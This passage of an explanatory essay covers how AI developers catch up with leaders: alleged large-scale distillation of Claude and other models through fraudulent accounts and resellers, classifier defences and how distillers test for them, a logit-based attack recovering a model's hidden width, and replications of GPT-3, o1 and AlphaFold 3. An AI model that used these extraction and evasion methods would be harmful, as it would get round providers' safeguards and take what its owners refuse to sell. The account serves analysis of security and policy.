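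So few examples can hardly have taught the model much new mathematics. The training mainly changed how it worked through problems. Its answers to the 2024 problems grew from about 1,100 tokens to about 14,000, and, like R1, it now often wrote "wait" or "alternatively" and changed course. When the researchers blocked those words, its score fell only slightly, which suggests that it had learned more than phrasing. It also improved from 34.9 to 60 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, although every training example was a mathematics problem.

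Other experiments show where a small sample stops being enough. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) compares students trained on about 1,000 selected examples with the ones DeepSeek had trained on its much larger set. At 32 billion parameters the two were level on GPQA, at about 60 percent, but on AIME problems the small set gave 37 percent and DeepSeek's gave 83. At 1.5 billion parameters the AIME scores were 7 and 40 percent. (The students started from somewhat different versions of Qwen, so the data may not explain all of this.)

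The method matters as well as the amount. *Harnessing Negative Signals* (2026) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model that matched DeepSeek's model of the same size on a mathematics test after training on 131,000 openly available solutions, including failed ones that distillers usually throw away. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) reports that small student models can do better with shorter, simpler reasoning than with a strong teacher's long chains. Lambert adds that some teachers unexpectedly make a student worse. A distiller therefore needs research skill, and some of what it learns is presumably unpublished too.

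### What American companies and agencies allege

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on February 23, 2026, it alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had still held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI and Google reported similar attempts on their own models the same month. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of holding 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5, a figure cited in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* by SCSP, a Washington think tank.

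In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported much larger numbers. The counts below are Anthropic's own, and each is a minimum.

| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July 2026 |
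| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | none | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | none | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count | |

The September counts add up to about 190 million. The June and September figures for Alibaba cover some of the same weeks, so adding them together would count those weeks twice.

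According to Anthropic, the companies reached Claude mostly through resellers that hide their customers' identities and run many accounts under false ones. SenseTime, another Chinese developer, allegedly bought records of other people's conversations with Claude. Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and kept exchanges for training. If so, people who thought they were using a Chinese model were sending private data to an American company.

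No outsider has verified these counts, and SCSP warns readers to treat them as allegations by the provider. Anthropic competes with the accused companies and has long supported controls on chip exports to China, so it gains if governments take the problem seriously. But it does offer some specific evidence, saying that account data led to individual researchers at DeepSeek and that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

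Anthropic can't observe how much training on its models' outputs improved a rival's finished model. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, called the gains "substantial" but could not quantify them precisely, according to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*.

The number of exchanges is a poor guide to their value. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens by February. That was enough to matter, since Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, used about 20 billion tokens of example answers in post-training. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect. On his assumption, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, though Anthropic says Alibaba also used Claude for ordinary research and engineering.

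On September 8 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) made broader accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the "core" of the companies' strategy and said DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million was misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained this way.

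The agencies' advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after DeepSeek had published R1 and V3. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 could at most have contributed to later updates, so the list can't show how much the original R1, which caused alarm in Washington, depended on American models.

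Reuters found evidence that doesn't depend on American companies or agencies. It reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents and found that distillation of American models had spread from universities into ordinary industrial use, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* in The Straits Times. In November 2024, for instance, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described choosing about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them and using the resulting 10,750 examples to train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba's researchers described using GPT-4 to produce training material in several languages. These documents show that the practice is common and openly discussed, but they provide little evidence about covert collection on the scale Anthropic alleges.

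### The Chinese response

The accused companies have said very little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied to Fox News when it reported the February allegations. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the Associated Press after the September advisory, according to the AP story in Broadband Breakfast, *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

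China's Commerce Ministry answered for them on September 9. It called the accusations baseless and said distillation is a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, including American ones that distil Chinese models. It also accused Washington of double standards and threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. The National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) has a translation. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state newspaper Global Times, said the agencies had provided no evidence.

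The officials were a little more flexible in private talks in Chengdu in July. They defended distillation as standard practice but said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, a US official told Reuters. They made no concrete commitment.

The charge of double standards has some force. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers build products on Chinese open models. The American companies also trained on other people's work, often without asking. Anthropic's copyright settlement with authors covered roughly 500,000 works that the company had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries, according to Fortune (2026). Still, building on a freely released model is different from using false identities to get one whose owner refuses to sell. The Commerce Ministry's reply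 defends distillation in general and doesn't address the alleged fake accounts.

### Defences and their cost

Developers hide a model's reasoning because it is the most valuable part of the output. OpenAI did not show users o1's full reasoning, and Google stopped displaying Gemini's. Lambert thinks Google probably did so for fear of distillation. Claude's customers see a summary. Users can still see the final answer, the code and the actions an agent takes, so a rival can train on those. Hiding the reasoning also deprives honest customers of a way to check how the model reached its answer.

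Distillers kept finding ways to extract the hidden text, and in the autumn Anthropic tightened its protection. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 12, 2026) reports early evidence that the measures had cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. The measures restrict how reasoning data can move between accounts and models, add classifiers that recognise attempts to extract it, and let the company ban networks of linked accounts faster.

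The percentage refers to reasoning tokens. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes Anthropic as saying that their extraction is 10 to 100 times lower than before. Anthropic made this measurement itself, and it covers only the company's own platform. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out that the drop doesn't prove that distillers have given up or that they aren't using other providers. There is some evidence that they switch. Anthropic says Zhipu stopped trying to collect cybersecurity answers from Claude Fable because of its safeguards, and turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, where it judged the safeguards to be weaker. One developer's defences may therefore do little unless other developers have them too.

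Anthropic puts the classifiers' false positive rate below 0.1 percent. If that applies to single requests, a business that sends 100,000 requests a day could have up to 100 of them wrongly blocked. Since September 24, Anthropic has also charged for some blocked requests to make repeated attempts expensive, so customers blocked by mistake may be charged too. Anthropic said it had turned away trillions of tokens of traffic, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Hindustan Times put the possible loss at 5 to 7 percent of revenue.

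The American agencies recommend going further, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). They advise providers to limit how deeply a model reasons for suspected distillers, vary its style, or switch them to a weaker model without telling them. For confirmed distillers, they suggest altering the answers. These measures would make the harvested data less useful, but a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing why. The agencies also note that distillers already test the quality of what they receive to detect such measures.

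A developer could stop offering its best model to outside programmers and use it only in its own products. Lambert doubts that any leading developer will do this soon, since selling that access is basic to its business. Toner warned the Senate that some defences could make American companies less competitive and divert resources from protecting against other threats, such as hacking and dishonest employees.

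### Is it illegal?

Distillation itself is legal. An American developer whose terms of service forbid it could sue for breach of contract, but would struggle to collect damages from a company in China.

No court has settled whether training on a rival's outputs can be trade-secret misappropriation. Such a claim is difficult because developers sell their models' answers openly. But the law counts misrepresentation as an improper way of acquiring a secret, which could cover accounts opened under false names. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a US appeals court held that copying millions of insurance quotes with a bot could be misappropriation even though anyone could look up a single quote. Toner suggested that distillation might be misappropriation if it lets a company recreate a competitor's training data. Hidden reasoning may be the easiest part of a model's output to defend in court, since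 the developer takes obvious steps to keep it from customers.

Lohn told a congressional commission in April that it was also uncertain whether the main federal statutes on computer fraud, digital copyright and economic espionage prohibit distillation. Copyright is an awkward basis for a legal claim because American law protects only what humans write. Senators had just introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which Lohn thought might be too weak to deter such theft.

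Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) considers computer-fraud charges a better fit than trade-secret charges, because the alleged conduct involved false credentials. But an indictment would be hard to enforce against people in China, and the article recommends trade restrictions and sanctions instead. The Commerce Department can restrict exports to a company if it has reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that the company is acting against US national security or foreign policy interests. That is much easier to show than a crime. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that such measures would be "on the table" where covert distillation became theft. Chinese developers have asked their industry regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection begins, according to one of Reuters' sources.

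### How much it contributes

Estimates of distillation's importance differ. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Researchers put the gap at three to six months, and Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates that it could almost double without distillation. Hindustan Times reports Khan's estimate but does not explain how he reached it.

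Toner testified that several other factors were "at least as important", among them the inventiveness of Chinese researchers, and that public information did not show how large a role distillation plays. She also stressed that distillation can only speed up or replace some stages of training and can't copy a whole model. This is compatible with Khan's estimate. If a follower is five months behind with distillation and would be nine months behind without it, distillation saves four months, but other factors must explain why the follower isn't two years behind.

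Lambert also argued that a follower still needs a lot of computing power and good training software, because in reinforcement learning a model has to learn largely from its own attempts, which a teacher's text can't replace. He did not think distillation was a crucial factor in Chinese developers' post-training, or that anyone could easily measure its effect in months. Hu and colleagues, however, found that for a model with no previous reinforcement learning, copying 920 solutions helped more than reinforcement learning on thousands of problems. Both can be true if distillation quickly brings the follower's model part of the way to its teacher's level and the rest requires the follower's own work. Distillation would then help less the closer the follower was to the teacher.

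SCSP notes that comparing the two countries' benchmark scores over time can't separate China's own progress from gains due to distillation. On the index it uses, the American lead grew again during 2025, when the agencies say the campaigns were already under way.

Anthropic's October measures may provide better evidence. If distillation is the core of Chinese development and the cut in harvested data lasts, new Chinese models should start to fall further behind. But their developers may have stored enough data to delay the effect, or may be collecting it elsewhere.

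### Whether a copier can overtake

Bessent said in September that Chinese developers "can never get ahead of us" because they distil American models. Others compare them to a water-skier, who may briefly go faster than the boat but never passes it. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, seems to agree. According to a paraphrase by the Chinese technology blog LatePost, he told staff in July that the company would not use distillation to improve its models, because distilling would at best keep closing the gap and would make it hard to move ahead. He acknowledged that the decision was causing ByteDance to fall behind, which is some evidence that distillation helps, though from only one company.

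The mathematics of imitation partly supports Zhang. Both losses reward the student for behaving like the teacher, so a student that learned perfectly would only match it. But if the teacher solves a problem in three of ten attempts, the distiller can keep only those three, and the student then learns from better work than the teacher usually produces. The student can also combine the strengths of several teachers, as the agencies say Chinese companies try to do, and then improve through reinforcement learning. Lambert notes that Claude Sonnet was for a time ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and he gives much of the credit to distillation from Opus. He thinks it unlikely, but not impossible, that a Chinese model will pass the American frontier in a similar way.

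A follower that only copies also has to wait for the leader to release something. If leading developers keep their best models private, it can't distil them, and if they slow down, it will too. To overtake them, it would need its own ways of finding good training problems, grading answers and running reinforcement learning at scale, and buying a rival's answers gives it little practice at these. This worries some researchers at Chinese developers, especially if AI systems begin to build their own successors, because that may take infrastructure that distillers won't have. ByteDance has other income and can afford to offer weaker models while it builds that capacity, but a start-up that depends on selling its models may not be able to wait.

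## Rebuilding a method that was never described

A follower that neither hires the leader's engineers nor trains on its outputs must work out the method itself. The law allows this, and a follower that succeeds understands its method well enough to improve it.

Because the rival's product proves that the goal can be reached, a disappointing first result looks more like a mistake to fix than a sign that the idea is bad. The product's speed and price also hint at its design. To write one token, a server has to read from memory all the weights which that token uses, so

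tokens per second ≤ M / W

where M is the amount of data the server can read per second and W is the size of those weights. If a server that reads 20 terabytes a second writes 100 tokens a second for one user, each token uses at most 200 gigabytes of weights. The limit no longer holds if the software drafts several tokens at once and checks them together, which is a common trick. The price is a weaker clue, since outsiders don't know the profit margin.

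A customer can sometimes recover an exact number from a model's design, such as its internal width. A language model's last step turns a list of h internal numbers, where h is the width, into a score for every token in its vocabulary, which may have 100,000 entries. However many sets of scores a customer collects, they vary in only h independent ways, so the customer can find h with standard linear algebra. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used this method to find the widths of two older OpenAI models for less than $20. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make the attack harder.

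A company trying to replicate a leading AI product can find many parts of the method in published papers, including some that the leading company's own staff wrote before the company became secretive. It builds a first version from these parts, measures how far that version falls short of the product, looks for signs of what is wrong, and tests fixes. It can stop when its scores match the product's, and it may never learn whether the leading company used the same fixes.

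### GPT-3

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020 but kept the weights, the training software and the filtered data. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's 2022 case studies for Rethink Priorities, traces what other developers did next. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after GPT-3. Meta was the first developer to openly try to copy GPT-3 and announce that it had succeeded, which it did with OPT-175B after 23 months. OPT-175B only just met Cottier's definition of a replication, which required the developer to train the model from scratch with an identical architecture and reach scores within 2 percent of the original's.

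| Cottier's estimates | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All computing, including experiments | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The figures are rough. Cottier thought GPT-3's final run could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $33 million. Most of the saving came from newer chips, which were up to six times as efficient for this work. Meta also reported using 47 percent of its chips' peak speed, compared with 21 percent for GPT-3, though the two companies may have measured this differently.

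Cottier concluded that followers lacked computing power above all, and after that people with the skill to use it. A team needed at least two years of combined experience in training models with billions of parameters. Skill and money could partly replace each other, which Cottier expressed in a simple model equivalent to

B = K × P × D / U

B is the total computing budget. P is what the final run would cost at list price if the chips always ran at peak speed, about $820,000 for a copy of GPT-3 in 2022. K is the ratio of the project's total computing to the final run's, D is the share of the list price that the developer actually pays, and U is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach. A top developer with its own chips might have K = 2, D = 0.3 and U = 0.5, and spend about $1 million. A less experienced team that rents its chips might have K = 5, D = 0.63 and U = 0.3, and spend $8.6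 million. Cheaper chips explain part of the difference, but K and U, which depend mostly on skill, alone make the project four times as expensive.

Missing information seems to have set followers back much less. According to Rethink Priorities, having all of a model's training settings saves about 8 percent of the computing needed to copy it. The lack of public training software delayed Meta by about two weeks and EleutherAI, an independent research group with no funding, by about two months. EleutherAI lost roughly another month because it had no large data set and no public software for making one. Cottier did not think that data or algorithmic insights had held followers back much, since most of the insights had become public.

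Google and DeepMind already had the chips, data and engineers. Cottier thought they mainly lacked the belief that much larger language models would be so useful and would improve so predictably with size. DeepMind had begun to scale up its models before GPT-3 appeared, and passed it in seven months. Google needed about 18 months to produce PaLM, its first clearly better model. A former Google engineer told Cottier that the company plainly had the resources to build something like GPT-3 earlier, but may not have considered it a priority. Cottier's best guess was that knowing about GPT-3 brought both companies' work forward by six months, with a range of one to 18 months.

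The lesson that scaling up models improves their performance can be stated in one sentence, and OpenAI published it twice in 2020, in its papers on scaling laws and GPT-3. Cottier estimated that even if OpenAI had published neither, another developer would have discovered the scaling laws or built a model as capable as GPT-3 within about six months, with a range of one to 18 months.

The figure of 23 months is probably too low. In a later comment, Cottier wrote that he would probably no longer class OPT-175B as a successful replication. He had known of only one other explicit attempt, by EleutherAI, which produced a much smaller and weaker model, so by this stricter standard both attempts had failed.

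Jingfeng Yang's *Why did all of the public reproduction of GPT-3 fail?* (2023) suggests several reasons why Meta's OPT-175B fell short of GPT-3. OpenAI trained a classifier to remove low-quality web pages but did not publish enough about its data processing for others to repeat it. Meta used no such filter, and its collection of text was smaller, at 180 billion tokens against GPT-3's 500 billion, and still contained many duplicates. Both models were trained on 300 billion tokens, so Meta must have trained OPT-175B on much of its text more than once. Yang also blamed Meta's 16-bit number format and its many changes to the settings during training.

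If Yang is right about the data, Cottier underrated what OpenAI had withheld. But Yang compared finished models that differed in a dozen ways, and no one had the money to retrain OPT-175B with only one thing changed. Meta's LLaMA, released in February 2023, 33 months after GPT-3, was the first widely available model that clearly beat GPT-3 on most standard tests. Meta made it far smaller than GPT-3 and trained it on much more text, following a scaling result that DeepMind had published in the meantime, so it was not a copy.

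Image generators spread much faster. OpenAI showed DALL-E 2 in April 2022, and by August anyone could download Stable Diffusion, which had similar abilities. Cottier pointed to the lower cost of computing. Stable Diffusion needed about a sixth of GPT-3's training compute and used chips about six times as efficient, so it cost about 1/36 as much to train.

### From o1 to R1 to DAPO

OpenAI released a preview of its reasoning model o1 on September 12, 2024. In the announcement, OpenAI credited reinforcement learning and included charts showing o1's score on a mathematics contest rising steadily with more training and more time to think. It also published a few complete examples of o1's reasoning. Customers later saw only summaries, but they paid for the hidden tokens, so they knew how long the reasoning was. OpenAI did not publish the algorithm, the practice problems or how it graded attempts.

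Outsiders had several theories. Perhaps OpenAI had trained a second model to grade every step of the reasoning, or perhaps o1 searched through a tree of possible next steps, as chess programs do. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, reported that DeepSeek had tried both ideas without success. It got good results from something simpler, an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which it had published in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared. The model attempts each problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and each attempt gets a value

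A = (r − m) / s

where r is the attempt's reward, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for all attempts at that problem. Say 4 of 16 attempts are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Then A is 1.73 for each right attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. Training makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely.

DeepSeek applied this directly to its base model, V3, without first showing it any worked examples. The model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent, close to the 74.4 percent of o1's September version. R1, which went through several more stages of training, reached 79.8 percent, slightly above o1's December version.

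DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, a little over four months after the o1 preview. It later put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000, on top of the cost of V3. DeepSeek may have benefited somewhat from OpenAI's models. Americans have accused it of distillation, and Guo and colleagues separately wrote in a longer version of the paper that the web pages used to train V3 contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, which DeepSeek had not collected on purpose.

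*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) notes that R1's weights came with a permissive licence but without the training data. Other developers therefore had to rebuild the method in turn. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) surveyed their attempts and found that DeepSeek had released neither the data nor the settings for its two main kinds of training, supervised learning on worked examples and reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's January paper gave the equations for GRPO, its reinforcement learning algorithm, but not the values of the constants that control how far the model may change during training.

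One of these attempts, by ByteDance and Tsinghua University, shows how much such details can matter. In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) complained that both OpenAI and DeepSeek had concealed key details. They trained Alibaba's base model Qwen2.5-32B with GRPO as published, and it scored 30 percent on the 2024 AIME, whereas DeepSeek had reached 47 percent when it tried its method on the same base model.

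They found several faults in the training and added one remedy after another.

| Version | AIME 2024 score (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO as published | 30 | |
| Leave out attempts that hit the length limit | 36 | 6 |
| Let rare tokens gain probability faster | 38 | 2 |
| Penalise overlong answers gradually | 41 | 3 |
| Give every token equal weight | 42 | 1 |
| Skip problems with all attempts right or all wrong | 50 | 8 |

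The software cut off attempts that exceeded the length limit and marked them as failures, so a sound argument could count as wrong merely for being long. Yu and colleagues first ignored these attempts and later added a penalty that begins at 16,384 tokens and grows steadily until the cut-off at 20,480.

GRPO also limits, or "clips", how much one update can change a token's probability, usually to 20 percent in either direction. A token with a probability of 1 percent can rise only to 1.2 percent, while one at 90 percent can rise all the way to 100. Unusual ideas therefore stay rare and the model's attempts soon look alike, which leaves it little to learn from. Yu and colleagues raised the upper limit to 28 percent and kept the lower one at 20.

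The next change was to give all tokens equal weight. GRPO gives each attempt the same weight whatever its length, so a token in a long attempt counts for less than one in a short attempt. As a result, good long reasoning was rewarded too little and rambling was penalized too little. The change added only one point, but it made training more stable.

The last remedy brought the largest gain. If all 16 attempts at a problem are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean, A is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. This happened with more and more problems as the model improved, so Yu and colleagues kept drawing new ones until every problem in the batch had both right and wrong attempts.

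Each remedy would fit in a paragraph, so these are page-sized secrets as defined earlier. Yu and colleagues had to find them by experiment because small changes in data or settings grew into large differences during training, often contrary to careful predictions. The gains in the table might have differed if they had added the remedies in another order. The contest has only 30 questions, so the final lead of three points over DeepSeek amounts to less than one question, and Yu and colleagues do not report how much the score varies when the same training is repeated. A shortfall of 17 points is much harder to attribute to chance.

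DeepSeek had faced some of the same problems. In the longer version of its paper, published in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek credits one researcher with a large clipping limit that improved GRPO. It also discloses that it regularly updated the reference model, an earlier copy of the model that GRPO uses to keep the new one from changing too much. Yu and colleagues had removed that constraint altogether. The two teams had independently found that the standard algorithm restricted the model too much, and they loosened the restrictions in different ways.

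ByteDance had plenty of chips and skilled people, so this case comes unusually close to isolating the effect of missing technique. Its paper appeared on March 17, eight weeks after R1. The delay might have been much longer if DeepSeek had not published the basic algorithm. ByteDance may also have been working on reasoning models well before January.

Many other groups avoided the problem by training on R1's own reasoning. One of these projects, Light-R1, scored 73.0 percent on the 2024 AIME, against 72.6 for DeepSeek's own distilled model of the same size, according to a survey by Zhang, Deng and colleagues. Only Light-R1 and one other project in the survey reported properly checking their training sets for test questions. Several popular sets contained questions from MATH-500, a common mathematics test, so some replications probably look better than they are.

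### AlphaFold 3

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 predicts the three-dimensional shapes that proteins form with other molecules, such as DNA and drugs. DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, which designs drugs, described it in *Nature* on May 8, 2024, but did not release the code. Scientists could use it only through a website that limited daily predictions and offered only a short list of small molecules, which ruled out most drug research. More than a thousand people signed a letter of protest. DeepMind promised to release the code within six months and did so on November 11, with the weights available to academics on request.

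By then several teams had built their own versions. They had far more to work with than anyone trying to copy o1, because the paper included detailed pseudocode (a program written out for human readers) and most of the training data came from the Protein Data Bank, a free public archive. Baidu published HelixFold3 in August 2024, and the start-up Chai Discovery published Chai-1 in September. In November a team at MIT published Boltz-1 with its training code and allowed anyone to use it commercially. The team estimated that it had used about a quarter of the computing AlphaFold 3 needed.

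Ligo Biosciences, a start-up that began rebuilding AlphaFold 3 that summer, found errors in the pseudocode. One block lacked residual connections, which carry a layer's input past it to the next layer. Deep networks train badly without them. One term in the loss also had the wrong weight. An experienced engineer could spot both errors because they departed from common practice, but someone who copied the pseudocode exactly would have built a model that trained poorly.

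On one well-known test of fitting small molecules into proteins, Chai-1 succeeded in 77 percent of cases and AlphaFold 3 in 76 percent. But AlphaFold 3 outperformed Chai-1, Boltz-1, HelixFold3 and ByteDance's Protenix on most tasks in *FoldBench*, a broader 2025 benchmark of structures unlike those in the training data. The copies were notably weaker at predicting how antibodies attach to their targets, although AlphaFold 3 also failed on more than half of these cases.

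OpenFold, a group of academic and industrial laboratories, aimed to reproduce AlphaFold 3 exactly, with all the training data public. In October 2025, almost a year and a half after the AlphaFold 3 paper, it released a preview that it said did not yet match the original in every category. The groups replicating AlphaFold 3 had come close within months, then spent a year or more working on the remaining gap. That gap may not matter to a company that needs only a useful tool, but it will matter to a drug designer who works with antibodies.

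Some of the models that followed AlphaFold 3 can also do things it cannot. Boltz-2, which the MIT team and its partners released in June 2025, predicts how strongly a small molecule binds to a protein. Isomorphic Labs announced a more accurate successor to AlphaFold 3 in February 2026, but this time it published the model's scores and not its method.

### Recipes that anyone can follow

A few developers publish everything. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, released its Olmo 3 models in November 2025 with the weights, the training data, the code and many intermediate checkpoints. Its largest model, with 32 billion parameters, took about 56 days on 1,024 chips. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, that is

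1,024 × 24 × 56 × $2 ≈ $2.75 million

A follower with that much money could repeat the whole process, and one with less could start from a late checkpoint and repeat only the last stages. Researchers can also change one part of the recipe and keep the rest. The institute did this in March 2026 with Olmo Hybrid, which replaced part of the Transformer design with a mechanism that needs less computation. Olmo Hybrid matched Olmo 3's score on a general knowledge test after training on about half as much text.

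Other open recipes include Apertus, from a group of Swiss universities, and Marin, a project led from Stanford that publishes its experiments as they run, including failed ones. Nvidia has released training recipes and much of the data for its Nemotron 3 models.

These recipes trail the frontier by an amount that depends on the test. In March 2025 an earlier Olmo model became the first fully open one to beat GPT-4o mini, a cheap OpenAI model then eight months old, on a set of academic tests. In December 2025 Olmo 3.1 scored about 80 percent on the 2024 AIME, roughly what R1 had scored eleven months before, though the contest questions had by then been public for almost two years. On GPQA Diamond, the set of hard science questions, Olmo 3.1 scored under 60 percent, while R1 had scored 71.5. R1 is about 20 times larger, which probably helps it store more facts. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the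 same week as Olmo 3.1, scored 100 percent on the 2025 AIME, compared with 78 percent for Olmo 3.1.

Olmo 3's developers also took a shortcut: before reinforcement learning, they trained the reasoning models on examples generated by R1 and one of Alibaba's models. Anyone can download these examples and repeat the step, but the recipe does not include a way to produce such reasoning without an existing model.

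### The attempts nobody reports

The record of replications probably makes copying look faster than it is. A company that tries to match a rival's product and fails has no reason to announce it, and its engineers may not know why they failed. A weak result can have many causes, and few journal editors want a paper that doesn't identify the right one. EleutherAI's attempt to replicate GPT-3 is known because the group worked in public and had a useful smaller model to release. Some of the groups that fell short of R1 did publish, but they generally presented their work as a new training method.

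Timing adds to the bias because the average time to copy a product leaves out followers who haven't finished yet. Suppose many followers try to copy a product, each has the same chance of succeeding in any given month, and they need 24 months on average. After 24 months, 63 percent will have succeeded, and those will have taken only ten months on average. Cottier's study, which covered a little over two years, had this problem.

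Researchers also tend to study products that somebody has copied, since there is little to write about the others. GPT-3, o1 and AlphaFold 3 all became famous partly because so many people rushed to imitate them. If a less well-known training method gave its owner a small advantage for three years and no outsider ever identified it, it would not appear in any list of cases.

Developers that keep their successes to themselves can look further behind than they are. DeepMind had Gopher for a year before publishing it in December 2021. A researcher who counted only published models would have put DeepMind 19 months behind OpenAI, when the actual gap was seven months.

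## How much of a leading developer's advantage is unpublished technique

The histories of GPT-3, o1 and AlphaFold 3 leave out any method that no outsider ever identified. Comparing many models can partly get around this, because a developer with better methods should produce models that score higher than their computing power would predict, even if nobody else knows the methods. The main attempt at such a comparison is *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), by the MIT researchers Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson. It uses scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to estimate how much of the difference between models came from training compute and how much from the company that made them.

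### Turning a score into a compute factor

They fitted the equation

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

where y is a model's score, corrected for lucky guesses. The left side is the log-odds of the score. It is zero at 50 percent and stretches the scale near 0 and 100, where each further point is harder to gain. On the right, β₀ is a constant and c is the training compute, which the researchers took to be six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. They estimated β at 0.789, so ten times the compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds, enough to lift a model from 50 to 69 percent.

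The other terms cover everything except compute. δ depends only on when the model came out (the researchers used three periods of about nine months to a year) and captures what developers in general had learned by then. ν depends on the company and is the "secret sauce" of the title. Ten companies each have their own value, measured against a baseline group of small developers. ε is the remainder, which is specific to each model.

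A small developer could make up for Microsoft's better methods by using more compute. It would need M times as much, where β log₁₀(M) = ν, so

M = 10^(ν / β)

Dividing Microsoft's coefficient of 1.407 by 0.789 gives 1.78, and 10 to the power 1.78 gives a compute factor of about 60. The other compute factors are calculated the same way.

| Effect | Coefficient | Divided by 0.789 | Compute factor |
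|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1.407 | 1.78 | about 60 |
| OpenAI | 0.805 | 1.02 | 10.5 |
| DeepSeek | 0.282 | 0.36 | 2.3 |
| Shared progress, first period to last | 0.692 | 0.88 | 7.5 |

OpenAI's figure is nearly useless because the data include so few of its models. The coefficient has a standard error of 0.692, and a rough 95 percent range for the compute factor is 0.2 to about 550. The estimates for Anthropic and xAI are just as imprecise. The figure for shared progress also looks odd. Its coefficient for the middle period is 0.702, which, taken literally, would mean that developers in general learned nothing useful between early 2024 and early 2025.

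### What the study found

Compute explained 32 percent of the variation in scores across all 809 models and 45 percent among the major companies' models. Company effects explained 14 to 34 percent, depending on the sample, and shared progress explained 3 to 10 percent. Because these factors overlap, Mertens and colleagues divided the credit using a Shapley decomposition, which adds the factors to the equation in every possible order and averages how much each one improves the fit.

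Differences between individual models accounted for between a third and a half of the variation. Among the major companies, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th, after allowing for the company and the release date. That is equivalent to the difference between scoring 50 percent and 78 percent. So a company's good methods don't benefit all its models equally, perhaps because some models are experiments or serve special purposes.

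The researchers attributed 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to compute. They calculated 77 percent for Llama 2 70B, the best model in their first period, and 88 percent for GPT-4.5, the best in the last. They concluded that no company or country was likely to stay ahead without superior access to compute.

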